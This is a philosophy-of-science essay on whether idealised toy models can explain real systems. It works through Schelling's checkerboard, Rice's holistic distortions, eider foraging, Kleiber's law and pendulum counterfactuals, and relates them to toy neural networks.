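# Can Idealised Toy Models Explain Real Systems? Counterfactual Patterns, Universality and Toy Neural Networks

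## What is an idealised model, and why is it puzzling that one could explain?

A scientific model is an object, a set of equations or a computer program that researchers study to learn about a real system or class of systems, called the model's target. Models almost never match their targets in full. For example, a textbook calculation of the Earth's orbit ignores every body except the Sun and the Earth, yet it gives very nearly the right ellipse. Many models depart much further from their targets, and philosophers of science have argued for decades over whether, and how, such models can explain anything. The question now also matters to researchers who study small artificial neural networks in the hope of explaining large ones.

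A model can depart from its target by abstraction, which leaves something out, such as the colour of a pendulum, or by idealisation, which introduces something false, such as a gas with infinitely many molecules or a market of perfectly rational traders. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, use "idealisation" for both, because they hold that either way the modeller asserts something literally false of the target. The narrower use is worth keeping because an omission can leave the rest of the model true, and it is then not very puzzling that the model could explain. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. A modeller who studies house-moving without mentioning income has abstracted, while one who assumes that every household can afford every house has idealised.

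A toy model is a very simple, strongly idealised model that researchers study because they can understand it completely. There is no sharp boundary between toy models and other models. Complex climate models are towards the other end of the scale of simplicity, and scientists can solve them only by computer simulation.

### Schelling's checkerboard

One of the best-known toy models concerns how neighbourhoods divide by colour. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) scattered two kinds of counter at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving about a third of the squares empty. Each counter stands for a resident, whose neighbours are the counters on the eight surrounding squares. A resident is content if at least half of these neighbours are of the same kind as the resident. Discontented residents move to the nearest empty square where they would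 be content, and the moves continue until everyone is content.

A board of three rows and four columns is enough to show how the rule works. X and O are the two kinds of counter, a dot is an empty square, and the discontented counters move in reading order.

```
start         after one move    after two moves
X X . O       X X . O           X X . O
. O X O       . . X O           . X . O
X . . O       X . O O           X . O O
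```

Three counters start out discontented. The O in the second column has four neighbours, all X's. The empty squares beside it border only on X's, so it moves one square down and one across, where two of its three neighbours are O's. (An empty square in the top row is just as near and would also do, with almost the same ending.) The X in the middle row goes next, because only one of its five neighbours is an X. It moves one square left, to where the O was, and now three of its four neighbours are X's. The X in the bottom corner was discontented because its only neighbour was an O, but by its turn its only neighbour is an X, so it stays. Every counter is now content, and the share of neighbouring pairs that are alike has risen from 4 of 11 to 8 of 9.

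On Schelling's full board, 43 of the 138 counters began with fewer neighbours of their own kind than their rule required, and on average about half of a counter's neighbours were of its own kind. When the moves stopped, that share was four-fifths for one kind and five-sixths for the other, although no counter's rule required more than half. The proportion of counters with no unlike neighbours rose from about 10 to about 40 per cent. When Schelling moved the same counters in a different order, the separation was even sharper.

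The amount of segregation depends heavily on the minimum share of like neighbours set for each counter. When the two groups were equal in size and the minimum was about one-third, Schelling found only slight segregation, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one. When the minimum was a half or higher, there were four or more. Segregation rises steeply as the minimum increases from roughly 35 to 50 per cent. Reutlinger and colleagues describe the model with a minimum of about 30 per cent, a level at which Schelling's equal-sized groups stayed fairly mixed. But when one group was twice the size of the other, a minimum of about one-third raised the minority's ratio of like to unlike neighbours from 1:2 to 2:1.

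Schelling concluded that an observer usually cannot infer people's motives from the pattern they produce together. In one trial, the rule required each counter to have three of its own kind on the eight surrounding squares and set no condition on the other kind. Just over 75 per cent of the counters' neighbours still ended up being of their own kind.

Very little about Schelling's board is true of a real city. Neighbourhoods do not consist of equal squares, and no city began with its residents placed at random. All of Schelling's counters of one kind follow the same rule, whereas people differ in how much they care about who lives next door. People cannot always move when they are dissatisfied, and where they live depends heavily on income, education and the cost of space. Schelling himself pointed out that he had set aside the biggest factors, organised exclusion, legal or illegal, and the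 economic sorting of rich from poor, and he allowed that both might be greater social concerns than his own subject. Shalizi, in the online notebook entry *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model "extremely beautiful" but adds that it has "absolutely nothing to do with origins of racial segregation" as Americans actually practised it.

The choice of rule can also change the model's large-scale behaviour. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (2025) compares 54 versions of the rules, inspired by the variety in the published literature, and sorts them into three classes according to whether they have no, one or two phase transitions (abrupt changes in the overall pattern).

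### What it would be to explain

Schelling's readers have nonetheless taken the model to explain something. The fact or pattern that an explanation accounts for is its explanandum. Here the explanandum could be that Chicago was segregated in the 1960s, or that segregation can arise among people who would accept a mixed street. The checkerboard far more plausibly explains the second, since Chicago had banks, landlords and laws that the board lacks.

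An explanation gives the reason why some fact, the explanandum, holds. On many accounts, it does this by identifying what the explanandum depends on, especially its causes. Philosophers often express such dependence in counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different. If Schelling's counters had moved only when fewer than a third of their neighbours matched them, rather than fewer than half, the board would have stayed fairly mixed, so the clustering counterfactually depends on that threshold. It is counterfactually independent of the order of moves, because a different order would have changed which squares switched occupants but clusters would still have formed.

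Understanding is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) describes a widely held view that understanding something means grasping how its parts depend on one another, and so being able to anticipate how a change in one part would affect the rest. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding takes more than knowing an explanation. Bradford Skow argues that someone can know that litmus paper turned red because of the acid and still not understand why it did. Others reply that this standard would rule out most everyday understanding, including that of a cook who knows that onions are making his eyes water. There is more agreement that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands, because conspiracy theories often produce it. Toy models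 also tend to produce this feeling because they are so easy to follow, which is a reason to take some care before claiming that they explain.

### Three claims that do not fit together

The puzzle about idealised models consists of three claims, each of them plausible when taken alone:

- Only true accounts explain.
- Many of the models that scientists use to explain are false, even about the features that matter to the explanandum.
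- Those models do explain.

In *The explanation paradox*, Reiss (2012) presented a version of this trio for economics, argued that none of the proposed solutions works, and concluded that the paradox is "genuine and likely to stay". His version says only that economic models are false. The words "even about the features that matter" reflect a stronger claim that the philosopher Collin Rice (2018) makes about models across the sciences in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*. They make the puzzle harder to escape. There is nothing paradoxical about a street map that shows the parks in the wrong colour but is right about the streets. Schelling's model, however, is false about the residents' preferences, which are supposed to drive the result.

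The truth requirement has wide support. Reutlinger and colleagues find it, sometimes softened to approximate truth, in Carl Hempel's account of explanation by laws, James Woodward's causal account and most of their rivals. Some philosophers reject or loosen it. Sugden (2013), in *How fictional accounts can explain*, rejects it, arguing that an economic model is a fiction, a "credible world", that explains by its similarity to the real one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik hold that idealised models provide understanding, and that understanding does not always require truth. Rice allows a model to be false about what matters, as long as scientists can extract from it correct information about what the explanandum does and does not depend on. He justifies trusting that information by appeal to universality, meaning that systems with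 very different details can behave alike on a large scale.

Another response is to deny that the models are false in any way that matters. Rol (2013), in *Reply to Julian Reiss*, rejects the charge of falsehood and calls for a closer look at what "truth" may mean. Nguyen, in *It's not a game* (2020), argues that a toy model represents its target accurately if its users interpret it properly. More complex models do much the same, but with more precision and less generality. The most popular response, which Rice calls the standard view, is to accept that the models contain falsehoods but hold that these concern only features that make no difference to what is being explained.

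The remaining claim is that the models explain. Alexandrova and Northcott (2013), in *It's just a feeling*, reject it for economics and advise distrust of the intuition behind it. Reutlinger and colleagues keep a weaker version, arguing that some toy models give only a how-possibly explanation, which shows how something could come about, and not a how-actually explanation, which shows how it did. Schelling's board model fits that description well, and his caution about the processes he had left out suggests that he would not have claimed much more for it.

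### Neural networks, large and small

In machine learning, the target is itself an artefact. An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With inputs 3 and 2 and weights 1 and −0.5, the unit outputs 2; with weights −1 and 0.5, the sum is −2 and it outputs 0. This output is the unit's activation, which the next layer receives as input. Activations change with the network's input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A layer's width is the number of units in it, which is also the number of dimensions in which its activations can vary.

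Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The network processes an example, and a formula measures the error, which is how far the output is from the desired one. The training program then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses to solve its task, so anyone who wants to know it has to work it out afterwards.

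A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most current ones are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of activations for each piece, which is usually a word or part of a word. Its attention layers carry information from one position to another, and the ordinary layers between them process each position separately. Large language models have billions of weights or more.

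Anyone with a copy of such a model can read all of those numbers, which is more access than a sociologist has to a city, but nothing indicates what the numbers mean. This is why training a tiny network on artificial data is appealing. The researchers know exactly what the data contain because they made them. They can change one property at a time, retrain in minutes, inspect every weight, and sometimes work out the result by hand.

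Liu (2026), in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, points out that AI researchers can choose a simple or complex network and simple or complex data, whereas physicists can simplify their models but not the phenomena. Liu counts every combination as a toy model except a complex network on complex data. Like pennies on squared paper, a small network misdescribes something only when a researcher treats it as a stand-in, in this case for a large network. The researcher then idealises, for example by treating the large network as if it had a single layer, or human language as if it were a list of unrelated properties that occur at random.

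Liu also reports the usual complaint about such work, that what holds in a toy model may fail in a real one, and that even where it holds, "it may work for entirely different reasons". In one of his own examples, an image-generating network trained on photographs displayed an intriguing behaviour. A student trained a small network on simple two-dimensional data and saw the behaviour again, but could not tell whether the same mechanism produced it. The quantity the student measured in the toy also did not carry over to the original network.

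## Can a model's distortions be confined to what does not matter?

The student in Liu's example could not tell whether the small network and the image-generating one behaved alike for the same reason. On the standard view, a modeller has to know this, because a model explains only if it represents the difference-makers accurately (the features of the target without which the phenomenon being explained would have been different) and distorts only other features. Rice attributes this view to philosophers who disagree about much else, including why a falsehood is harmless.

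### Reasons for calling a falsehood harmless

For Ernan McMullin, the reason is that scientists can correct the falsehood later. They simplify in order to be able to calculate, and they expect to put the missing detail back as their science progresses. If the original result survives the correction, the simplification was never essential to it. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, is a good illustration. It relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount of gas n by means of a constant R, and physicists derive it by treating molecules as points that exert no forces on each other. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals allowed for the molecules' size and their mutual attraction, and obtained

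(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

where a measures the attraction and b the space that the molecules take up. For nitrogen at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, each correction changes the pressure by roughly 0.2 per cent, and the two pull in opposite directions. At several hundred atmospheres they matter a great deal. The corrected equation therefore also shows where the simpler law is safe to use. Correction does not always go so smoothly. *Deidealization*, a paper about the practice in economics, describes it as both habitual and challenging there.

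Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober count an idealisation as harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the model's prediction, even if no one ever makes the correction. Their examples are biologists' optimality models, which assume that natural selection alone has shaped a trait. These models leave out drift, random change in a population due to luck in who survives and breeds. Leaving out drift is harmless if including it would barely alter the predicted trait. Because this test allows small effects, harmlessness is a matter of degree.

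Often nobody knows the correct assumption, but modellers can try several false ones and see whether the result changes, which is called robustness analysis. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that when models with different assumptions lead to similar results, those results are relatively free of the details of any one model. Kuorikoski and colleagues, whom Rice also counts among the defenders of the standard view, apply the idea to economics. If economists can replace the assumption that people are self-interested with another assumption about behaviour and get the same results, then self-interest did not explain the results.

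The comparison of 54 versions of Schelling's checkerboard was a test of this kind, and the choice of rule mattered. However, this method cannot test an assumption that all the models share. If every version leaves out banks and landlords, agreement between the versions is no evidence that banks and landlords are irrelevant.

Michael Weisberg and Michael Strevens think the falsehoods serve a purpose. Weisberg uses "minimalist idealisation" to mean building models that contain only the core causal factors behind a phenomenon. Strevens divides an idealised model into the difference-makers and a set of false statements that point to things that make no difference. On his account, a modeller who includes a blatant falsehood may in effect be telling colleagues to ignore the feature it describes.

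### Boyle's law without collisions

The usual example is Boyle's law, which states that at a constant temperature the pressure of a thin gas doubles when its volume halves. Consider a cubical box with sides of length L and a molecule of mass m inside it, moving back and forth between two opposite walls at speed v. Each time the molecule bounces off the right-hand wall, its momentum changes by 2mv. It has to travel a distance of 2L before it hits that wall again, which takes a time of 2L/v, so its average push on the wall is 2mv ÷ (2L/v) = mv²/L. Adding up the pushes of N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall, L², gives

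P = Nm⟨v²⟩/V,

where V = L³ is the volume of the box and ⟨v²⟩ is the average of v² over all the molecules. (Real molecules move in every direction, but only the part of their motion towards the wall counts.) The temperature fixes ⟨v²⟩, so at a constant temperature P multiplied by V stays the same, which is Boyle's law.

This derivation assumes that every molecule crosses the box without hitting another. In ordinary air, a molecule collides with others billions of times a second and travels less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions. The assumption is therefore far from true, but the error does not affect the result. When two identical molecules meet head-on, they exchange velocities, so the effect on the walls is the same as if they had passed through each other. Glancing collisions do change how fast particular molecules move towards the wall. But collisions conserve the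 total energy, and in a gas at a steady temperature they do not change the average ⟨v²⟩.

Strevens tests whether a factor is a difference-maker by removing it from a correct causal model and checking whether the explanandum still follows. Boyle's law still follows without collisions between molecules, so these collisions are not difference-makers for it. According to Weisberg, theorists who explicitly assume there are no collisions assert that collisions are irrelevant.

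The result holds only for explanations of pressure. Gas molecules move at hundreds of metres per second, so if they never collided, the smell of an opened bottle of perfume would cross a room in a small fraction of a second. The smell spreads more slowly because collisions keep knocking the perfume molecules off course. Assuming that molecules never collide would therefore ruin an explanation of how smells spread, so nobody can call an idealisation harmless without stating what it is supposed to help explain.

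### Three assumptions about taking models apart

Rice (2019), in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, argues that all these versions of the standard view depend on some form of three assumptions:

- Target decomposition: in the real system, the contributions of the relevant features can be separated from those of the irrelevant ones.
- Model decomposition: in the model, the contributions of the accurate parts can be separated from those of the inaccurate ones.
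- Mapping: in a successful model, the accurate parts correspond to the relevant features of the target, and the inaccurate parts distort only irrelevant ones.

Rice does not attack target decomposition, because he thinks an account of modelling should avoid commitments about what the world is like where possible. He argues that many of the best scientific models, though not necessarily all models, violate the other two assumptions.

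Rice argues against model decomposition on the grounds that scientists often need their idealisations in order to use certain mathematics. Physicists who study gases treat the velocities of molecules as random and independent of one another. This lets them apply the central limit theorem, which implies that the sum of many independent random quantities has a bell-shaped distribution. The statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher applied the same approach to evolving populations, which he treated as infinitely large so that he could ignore genetic drift. Rice gives a similar account of physicists who treat a finite magnet or fluid as infinite in order to describe abrupt changes of state. He argues that in each case, whatever is accurate in the model can contribute only within a framework that distorts everything. He challenges defenders of the standard view to say what the ideal gas law would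 look like without its idealisations, and which part of it is accurate.

For the gas law, however, the challenge has a reasonable answer. Van der Waals's equation removes two of the law's main idealisations, and it reduces to the ideal law when a and b are zero. The derivation of Boyle's law above does not need the bell curve either, since any distribution of speeds with the same average v² gives the same pressure. Jones observes in *Don't Blame the Idealizations* that the law is exactly true of gases made up of non-interacting point masses in random motion whose collisions are perfectly elastic. The idealisations can therefore be read as stating the conditions under which the law holds, and a thin gas at room temperature comes close to meeting them.

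Rice concedes that being unable to do without an idealisation is different from being unable to separate its contribution from the rest of the model, but he treats the first as a test for the second. The test can go wrong, because an assumption that a calculation requires may still change the answer by a small, known amount. Whether scientists can do without an idealisation also depends on the mathematics they have, and McMullin was counting on that mathematics to improve, as it does over time.

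Rice argues against mapping because idealisations often distort the difference-makers themselves. One of his examples is the Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics. Suppose a gene comes in two variants, A₁ and A₂, with frequencies p and q. The model predicts that the three combinations will have the frequencies p² (two copies of A₁), 2pq (one of each) and q² (two copies of A₂) in every later generation. If p is 0.6, these are 36, 48 and 16 per cent. The model assumes an infinite population that mates at random, with no selection, mutation or migration. Rice points out that each of these assumptions is false of most real populations and concerns something that affects how they evolve. Assuming an infinite population, for example, leaves out drift, which affects every finite population.

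Whether that is a problem for the standard view again depends on what is being explained. The model helps to explain why inherited variation persists. If offspring were a blend of their parents, as many people once thought, random mating would halve the variation in each generation. Genes are passed on unblended, and drift removes on average only 1/(2N) of the genetic variation per generation in an idealised population of N breeding individuals, which is 1 per cent when N is 50. Drift is then a minor correction, and Elgin and Sober can call its omission harmless. But if the question is why a rare variant vanished from an island with 50 birds, drift may be most of the answer, and a model without it would not explain the loss. The example refutes the view that an explanatory model may never distort a factor that has any effect, but Elgin and Sober allow for small effects.

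### Why eiders rest when diving is easiest

Rice's most detailed example comes from *Interactions between rate processes with different timescales explain counterintuitive foraging patterns* (Heath, Gilchrist and Ydenberg 2010), which uses a model to explain the behaviour of common eiders, a species of sea duck. The birds winter around the Belcher Islands in Hudson Bay, in patches of water that strong tidal currents keep free of ice. They dive about 11 metres to the bottom, mainly for blue mussels. Dives take more time and energy as the current gets stronger. At about 1.2 metres per second, diving stops being worthwhile and the birds rest on the edge of the ice.

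When the tides are strong, the eiders dive most at the beginning and end of the foraging period and less at slack water in the middle, even though the current is weakest then and it would therefore seem the best time to dive. In *Can dive cycle models predict patterns of foraging behaviour?*, Heath, Gilchrist and Ydenberg (2007) had tested models based on the trade-off between time spent getting oxygen at the surface and time spent feeding at the bottom, and found that they did not predict the birds' pauses between dives. Heath reported in his doctoral thesis, *Diving and foraging by common eiders wintering in the Canadian arctic* (2007), that the pauses were longer than the birds needed to recover from a dive, so something other than shortness of breath was apparently keeping them at the surface.

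The 2010 model adds digestion. As Rice describes it, the model covers one 372-minute tidal cycle in one-minute steps. At each step, a bird can rest on the water, dive for food or haul itself out onto the ice, and each choice has a rate of energy use and a rate of energy gain. Heath and colleagues estimated from earlier observations how these rates vary with the current, and they used current speeds observed in the eiders' habitat, sorted into 13 categories. The model also tracks the amount of food in the bird's stomach and its stored energy, and it includes the energy the bird spends grinding up and digesting mussels.

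The best strategy is the one that gives the greatest net gain of energy over the whole cycle. In models of this kind, the computer usually finds it by working backwards. It first calculates the best choice in the last minute for every combination of stomach contents and energy stores. It then does the same for the minute before, taking into account what the bird will do next, and so on back to the start of the cycle.

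In the solution, the eiders fill their gullets and gizzards at the start of the foraging period, digest during slack water, and fill up again before the current becomes too strong. They do this because they can swallow mussels faster than they can digest them. A bird that waited for slack water would save energy on each dive, but its gut would be empty for the first part of the period. Filling up again at the end gives the eiders something to digest while they sit on the ice.

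Heath and colleagues compared these predictions with continuous observations of individual birds and with two simpler models, one based only on the time available for foraging and the other only on how profitable diving was at each moment. Rice reports that the full model fitted the observed diving best, although he does not say by how much. Classical foraging theory, which assumes that animals maximise their rate of gain on a single timescale, does worse still because it predicts that the birds will forage at a constant rate.

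Other evidence in the thesis may be better. Eiders forage in a different pattern when the tidal currents are weaker, and *Diving and foraging by common eiders wintering in the Canadian arctic* reports that the model correctly predicted this pattern too. A model could match one pattern by luck or because somebody adjusted it to fit, but it is harder to predict by luck how the pattern changes with the current.

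Rice accepts that the model explains the birds' behaviour, but argues that it is wrong about evolution. The explanation is supposed to be that natural selection favoured eiders that foraged in this way. To infer that evolution should produce the best strategy, biologists who use such models typically assume an infinite population, asexual reproduction, offspring that perfectly resemble their parents, and generations that do not overlap. They also assume that selection pressures never change and that energy gain is a good enough measure of reproductive success. No real population has ever evolved in this way. The biologists also compare strategies they consider relevant, which need not be the ones that actually competed.

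Selection is the main difference-maker in the explanation, so these falsehoods are not confined to irrelevant matters. Rice concludes that the model is a holistic distortion, meaning that its false assumptions pervade it and nobody can separate an accurate part from the rest. He thinks the model explains because it reveals how the eiders' foraging depends on certain constraints and trade-offs, even if that dependence holds in the model for quite different reasons than in the world.

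### Is the model accurate at a higher level?

A defender of the standard view can reply that Rice has misidentified the model's content. Nobody who uses the model believes that eiders reproduce asexually. The model's content, on this view, is that real eiders face a trade-off between the cost of diving in a current and the limits of their digestion, that selection has tended to favour birds that handle it well, and that the observed pattern is a good way of handling it. All of these claims could be accurate.

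The details of the eider case support this reply better than Rice acknowledges. The model uses real current speeds, apart from some rounding, and its costs and gains of diving are estimates from observation. Biologists assume infinite populations and perfect inheritance only after calculating the best strategy, when they argue that selection will bring a population to it, and Rice himself introduces the assumptions at that point. The model can therefore be divided, at least roughly, into a fairly accurate account of a duck's energy budget and a very inaccurate account of its evolution.

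The comparison with the two simpler models supports the same conclusion. All three are optimality models, so on Rice's account they need the same sort of assumptions about selection. They differ in what they include about tides and digestion, and the most complete of them made the best predictions. If Heath and colleagues had been badly wrong about how fast eiders digest mussels, assuming an infinite population would not have corrected the model's predictions. It looks very much as if an accurate part of the model provides the explanation.

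Rice discusses weaker versions of the standard view, such as Angela Potochnik's, which lets an explanation neglect some causes as long as it accounts for all the significant ones. He answers that in his cases the distortions affect significant causes too. That is a good answer to someone who wants to shorten the list of causes a model must get right, but the defender's claim is about the level of description. "Selection tends to favour birds that gain more energy" can be true whatever the details of inheritance, just as "the crowd moved towards the exit" can be true whatever route each person took. Rice comes close to granting this when he writes that the optimisation assumption captures a "general optimizing tendency" of the system.

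Rice comes closest to replying directly when he says that revealing a pattern of dependence is different from accurately representing the features involved and how they produce the outcome. This is true, and it counts against the stricter members of the opposing camp. Strevens requires the derivation in an explanatory model to mirror part of the causal process that produced the event. The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver require the parts of a mechanistic model to correspond to parts of the real mechanism. The eider model meets neither requirement where evolution is concerned. But James Woodward, whom Rice places in the same camp, requires only that a model be at least approximately true about the causal relations between the factors it cites and the outcome. If the timing of the eiders' dives depends on current and digestion as the model implies, the model meets Woodward's requirement.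 Rice's reply does not show otherwise, and in this case he and Woodward disagree mostly about whether to call such a model accurate.

The defender's move has a weakness, because a defender can always wait until a model has succeeded and then declare that its real content was whatever it got right. Rice complains that the standard view justifies idealisations after the fact, since modellers usually cannot know which features are irrelevant when they introduce them. To avoid this, a defender has to say in advance what the higher-level claim is and what would count against it. That is possible for the eiders, because the claim about digestion had consequences for weaker tides that could have turned out false. It may be much harder for some of Rice's examples from physics, such as a model of a fluid in which particles hop around a hexagonal grid.

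Reviewing Rice's *Leveraging Distortions* (2021) for the *Philosophical Review*, Andersen calls his holism refreshing and thinks that it fits scientific practice better than its rivals, which have to explain why scientists rely so heavily on something apparently irrational. Andersen's main criticism, described as mild, is that Rice says too little about truth and leaves the notion of accurate representation "hanging somewhat". Andersen would like to know what standards of accuracy apply when scientists evaluate a model as a whole. Andersen also describes universality as a way of identifying common causal structures in physically different systems. Rice would probably resist that description, since defenders of the standard view would happily call a shared causal structure an accurate part of a model.

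The missing standards seem to me a more serious problem than Andersen suggests.

Separable parts matter when a model fails. If a model has none, a wrong prediction counts against the whole model and doesn't show what to change. Heath and colleagues, however, could see that the earlier models accounted for oxygen and currents but left out digestion. When they added it, the predictions improved.

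## What does it take for a model and its target to share a counterfactual pattern?

Rice's and Woodward's accounts differ over whether to call the eider model accurate, but on both, the model explains the birds' diving only if it is right about what they would have done under other conditions, such as weaker tides. How strict this requirement is depends on what counts as being right, and there are reasons to suspect that it is too weak.

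### Questions about what would have been different

Woodward requires an explanation to show how the explanandum would have differed if the factors it cites had been different. Saatsi and Pexton (2013), in *Reassessing Woodward’s account of explanation*, discuss two examples he uses to motivate this requirement. The first deduces that a bird is black from the premises that all ravens are black and that the bird is a raven. The deduction is valid, but it doesn't explain the bird's colour, because it gives no idea of what would have made the colour different. The second example is the electric field around a long, thin, evenly charged wire. Physicists calculate the field by adding up the contributions of tiny pieces of the wire, and find that it is half as strong at twice the distance. They can repeat the calculation for a bent wire or an uneven charge, and so find out what the field depends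 on.

Woodward also wants the dependence to be causal, and he defines causes in terms of interventions. *Flagpoles anyone?* (Woodward 2022) defines an intervention on X as a manipulation that changes Y, if at all, only through the change in X. X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. Shortening a pendulum's string is an intervention on its length, but shortening it while taking the pendulum to the Moon is not, because the weaker gravity would also affect the swing. The causal claim can be true even if nobody carries out the intervention, since the definition concerns what would happen if somebody did.

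### Dependence without causes

Some explanations cite factors on which nobody could intervene. Saatsi and Pexton's example is Kleiber's law, which relates the rate B at which a resting organism uses energy to its body mass M:

B ∝ M^(3/4).

An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another therefore uses about 1,000 times as much energy. If energy use were proportional to surface area, the exponent would be 2/3 and the heavier animal would use only about 460 times as much. Biologists have arguably observed the law over 21 orders of magnitude and have long wondered why the exponent is 3/4.

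A model by West, Brown and Enquist derives the exponent from the branching networks, such as blood vessels, that carry supplies around the body. It assumes that the network reaches every part of the organism, that the smallest branches are the same size in all organisms, and that distribution uses as little energy as possible. In d dimensions, the same derivation gives an exponent of d/(d + 1), which is 3/4 for three-dimensional organisms and would be 2/3 if all organisms were effectively flat. The exponent thus depends on the number of dimensions, although it makes little sense to speak of manipulating that number. Saatsi and Pexton grant that the model is controversial but argue that it explains in the same way as the calculation for the charged wire. They conclude that scientific explanations of regularities explain by providing counterfactual information, whether or not that information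 is also causal.

Alexander Reutlinger defends a similar view, which he calls the counterfactual theory of explanation. An explanation consists of generalisations and statements about conditions that together entail the explanandum or make it probable. They must also support at least one counterfactual about how the explanandum would have been different. Reutlinger still requires these statements to be at least approximately true, so his theory admits new kinds of dependence but does not by itself admit models that are false about what matters.

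Alisa Bokulich accepts that fictions can explain. In *Models and Explanation* (2017), she sets three conditions for a model explanation: it must make essential reference to a model, the model must correctly capture patterns of counterfactual dependence in the target, and a "justificatory step" must specify where and how far scientists can trust the model. One of her examples concerns atoms in strong magnetic fields, whose spectra contain puzzling peaks. Physicists found that each peak corresponds to a closed orbit that an electron would follow if it obeyed classical mechanics. Electrons have no such orbits according to quantum mechanics, but Bokulich argues that the fictional orbits explain the peaks because they capture what the peaks depend on.

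Gordon Belot and Lina Jansson object that only the mathematics of classical mechanics enters this explanation, as a way of approximating quantum mechanics, and that the orbits themselves contribute nothing to it. King, in *On structural accounts of model-explanations*, also doubts that Bokulich's account captures how such highly idealised models explain. These objections concern what does the explaining, so physicists who reason about the orbits may still get the dependence right.

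Rice builds on Bokulich's account in demanding correct information about what the explanandum does and does not depend on. In *Understanding Realism* (2021), he bases an account of understanding on scientists' grasp of what would happen in other possible situations.

### Changing and translating in either order

To say that a model "captures" a pattern is still vague. An exact definition needs a translation between the variables of the target and those of the model, a range of changes, and a limit on the error. The model and the target share a counterfactual pattern if, for every change in the range, the following two procedures agree to within that limit:

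- Make the change in the target, observe the outcome, and translate it into the model's terms.
- Translate the target's starting state and the change into the model's terms, make the change in the model, and calculate the outcome.

Computer scientists who work on causal abstraction use conditions of the same general form.

A pendulum shows what the definition requires. A bob of mass m hangs on a string of length L, and someone pulls it aside to an angle θ from the vertical and lets go. Gravity pulls it back along its arc with a force of mg sin θ, where g is the strength of gravity, so Newton's second law gives

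mLθ″ = −mg sin θ,

where θ″ is the rate at which the angular speed changes. The mass appears on both sides and cancels. For small angles, measured in radians, sin θ is almost equal to θ. Putting θ in its place gives a regular swing with the period

T = 2π√(L/g).

The derivation assumes a point bob, a weightless string, and no air or friction. With g at 9.81 metres per second squared, the period is about 2.0 seconds for a one-metre pendulum and about 4.0 seconds for a four-metre pendulum.

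Suppose the target is a steel ball on a one-metre string, released at 10 degrees, and the change is to lengthen the string to four metres. In the first procedure, someone lengthens the real string and times the swing, which takes 4.02 seconds if air resistance and friction are negligible. In the second, someone sets L to 4 in the formula and gets 4.01 seconds, a difference of about 0.2 per cent. If the ball is released at 90 degrees instead, the real period is 4.74 seconds, 18 per cent longer than the formula gives. If the two results may differ by at most 1 per cent, the formula shares the real pendulum's pattern for release angles up to about 22 degrees.

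The definition also covers factors that make no difference. The formula has no variable for the mass of the bob, so replacing a steel ball with one twice as heavy translates into no change in the model. The real period doesn't change either, so the two procedures agree. They would disagree if a party balloon replaced the ball, because a balloon is light enough for the air to affect its period. The formula also has no variable for the release angle. Raising the angle from 5 to 10 degrees lengthens the real period by less than 0.2 per cent, but raising it from 10 to 90 degrees adds 18 per cent. Mass is therefore irrelevant to a heavy bob's period, as the formula implies, but the angle is irrelevant only while it stays small.

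Whether the two match can also depend on how one states the explanandum. At any fixed release angle, the real period is √(L/g) multiplied by a number that depends only on the angle, so quadrupling the string length of a pendulum released at 90 degrees exactly doubles its period. The small-angle formula gives the wrong number of seconds for this pendulum but the right ratio. Conversely, a rule that the period in seconds is twice the length in metres is almost perfect for a one-metre string, but for a four-metre string it gives 8 seconds instead of about 4.

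The modeller has to fix the translation before comparing the results. Otherwise, a defender of the formula could translate 4.74 seconds on the stopwatch as 4.01 seconds in the model, and choosing translations this way would make any model match any target.

The justificatory step is unusually easy for the pendulum, because physicists can solve the equation without treating sin θ as θ. The figures of 0.2 and 18 per cent come from this solution, which shows where the simpler formula is safe to use. Bokulich calls this kind of justification bottom-up. Justification can also come from the top down, through an overarching theory. Pexton (2013), in *Non-Causal Explanation in Science*, adds experiments and support from other models as further sources. Nobody has a full equation for a city, so using Schelling's checkerboard to explain Chicago would need a different justification.

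### Why the period does not explain the length

The same formula raises the main objection to counterfactual theories. Rearranged, it reads

L = gT²/4π².

As Saatsi and Pexton point out, it follows that if the period were twice as long, and gravity the same, the length would have to be four times as long. This is as true as the original statement about how the period depends on the length. But a pendulum is a metre long because somebody cut the string to that length, not because it takes two seconds to swing. The period doesn't explain the length, so correct counterfactual information is not enough for an explanation.

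Woodward answers that the period does not cause the length, and that interventions would show this. Moving a one-metre pendulum to the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, raises its period to 4.9 seconds but leaves its string a metre long. Lengthening the string, by contrast, changes the period. Woodward treats the classic flagpole example in the same way. The flagpole's shadow grows as the sun goes down, but the pole does not get taller.

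A clockmaker who wants a pendulum with a period of exactly two seconds will cut it to 99.4 centimetres. The clockmaker's intention, which existed before the pendulum did, explains the length, though the period itself can seem to explain it. If the clockmaker had wanted a different period, they would have made the pendulum a different length.

*Some Explanatory Issues with Woodward's Notion of Intervention* (2023) argues instead that mathematical or conceptual variation can replace intervention in the pendulum case, and concludes that the variables in the law stand in a symmetrical relationship. This is right about the formula, where we can fix any two of the quantities and solve for the third, but much less convincing about actual pendulums, because a string has a length even when it hangs still and has no period.

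The direction has to come from the target, and the definition of a shared pattern can include it by counting only interventions on the target as changes. "Double the period" is then not a well-defined change, because someone could do it by making the string four times as long or by finding a place where gravity is a quarter as strong, and these translate into different changes in the model.

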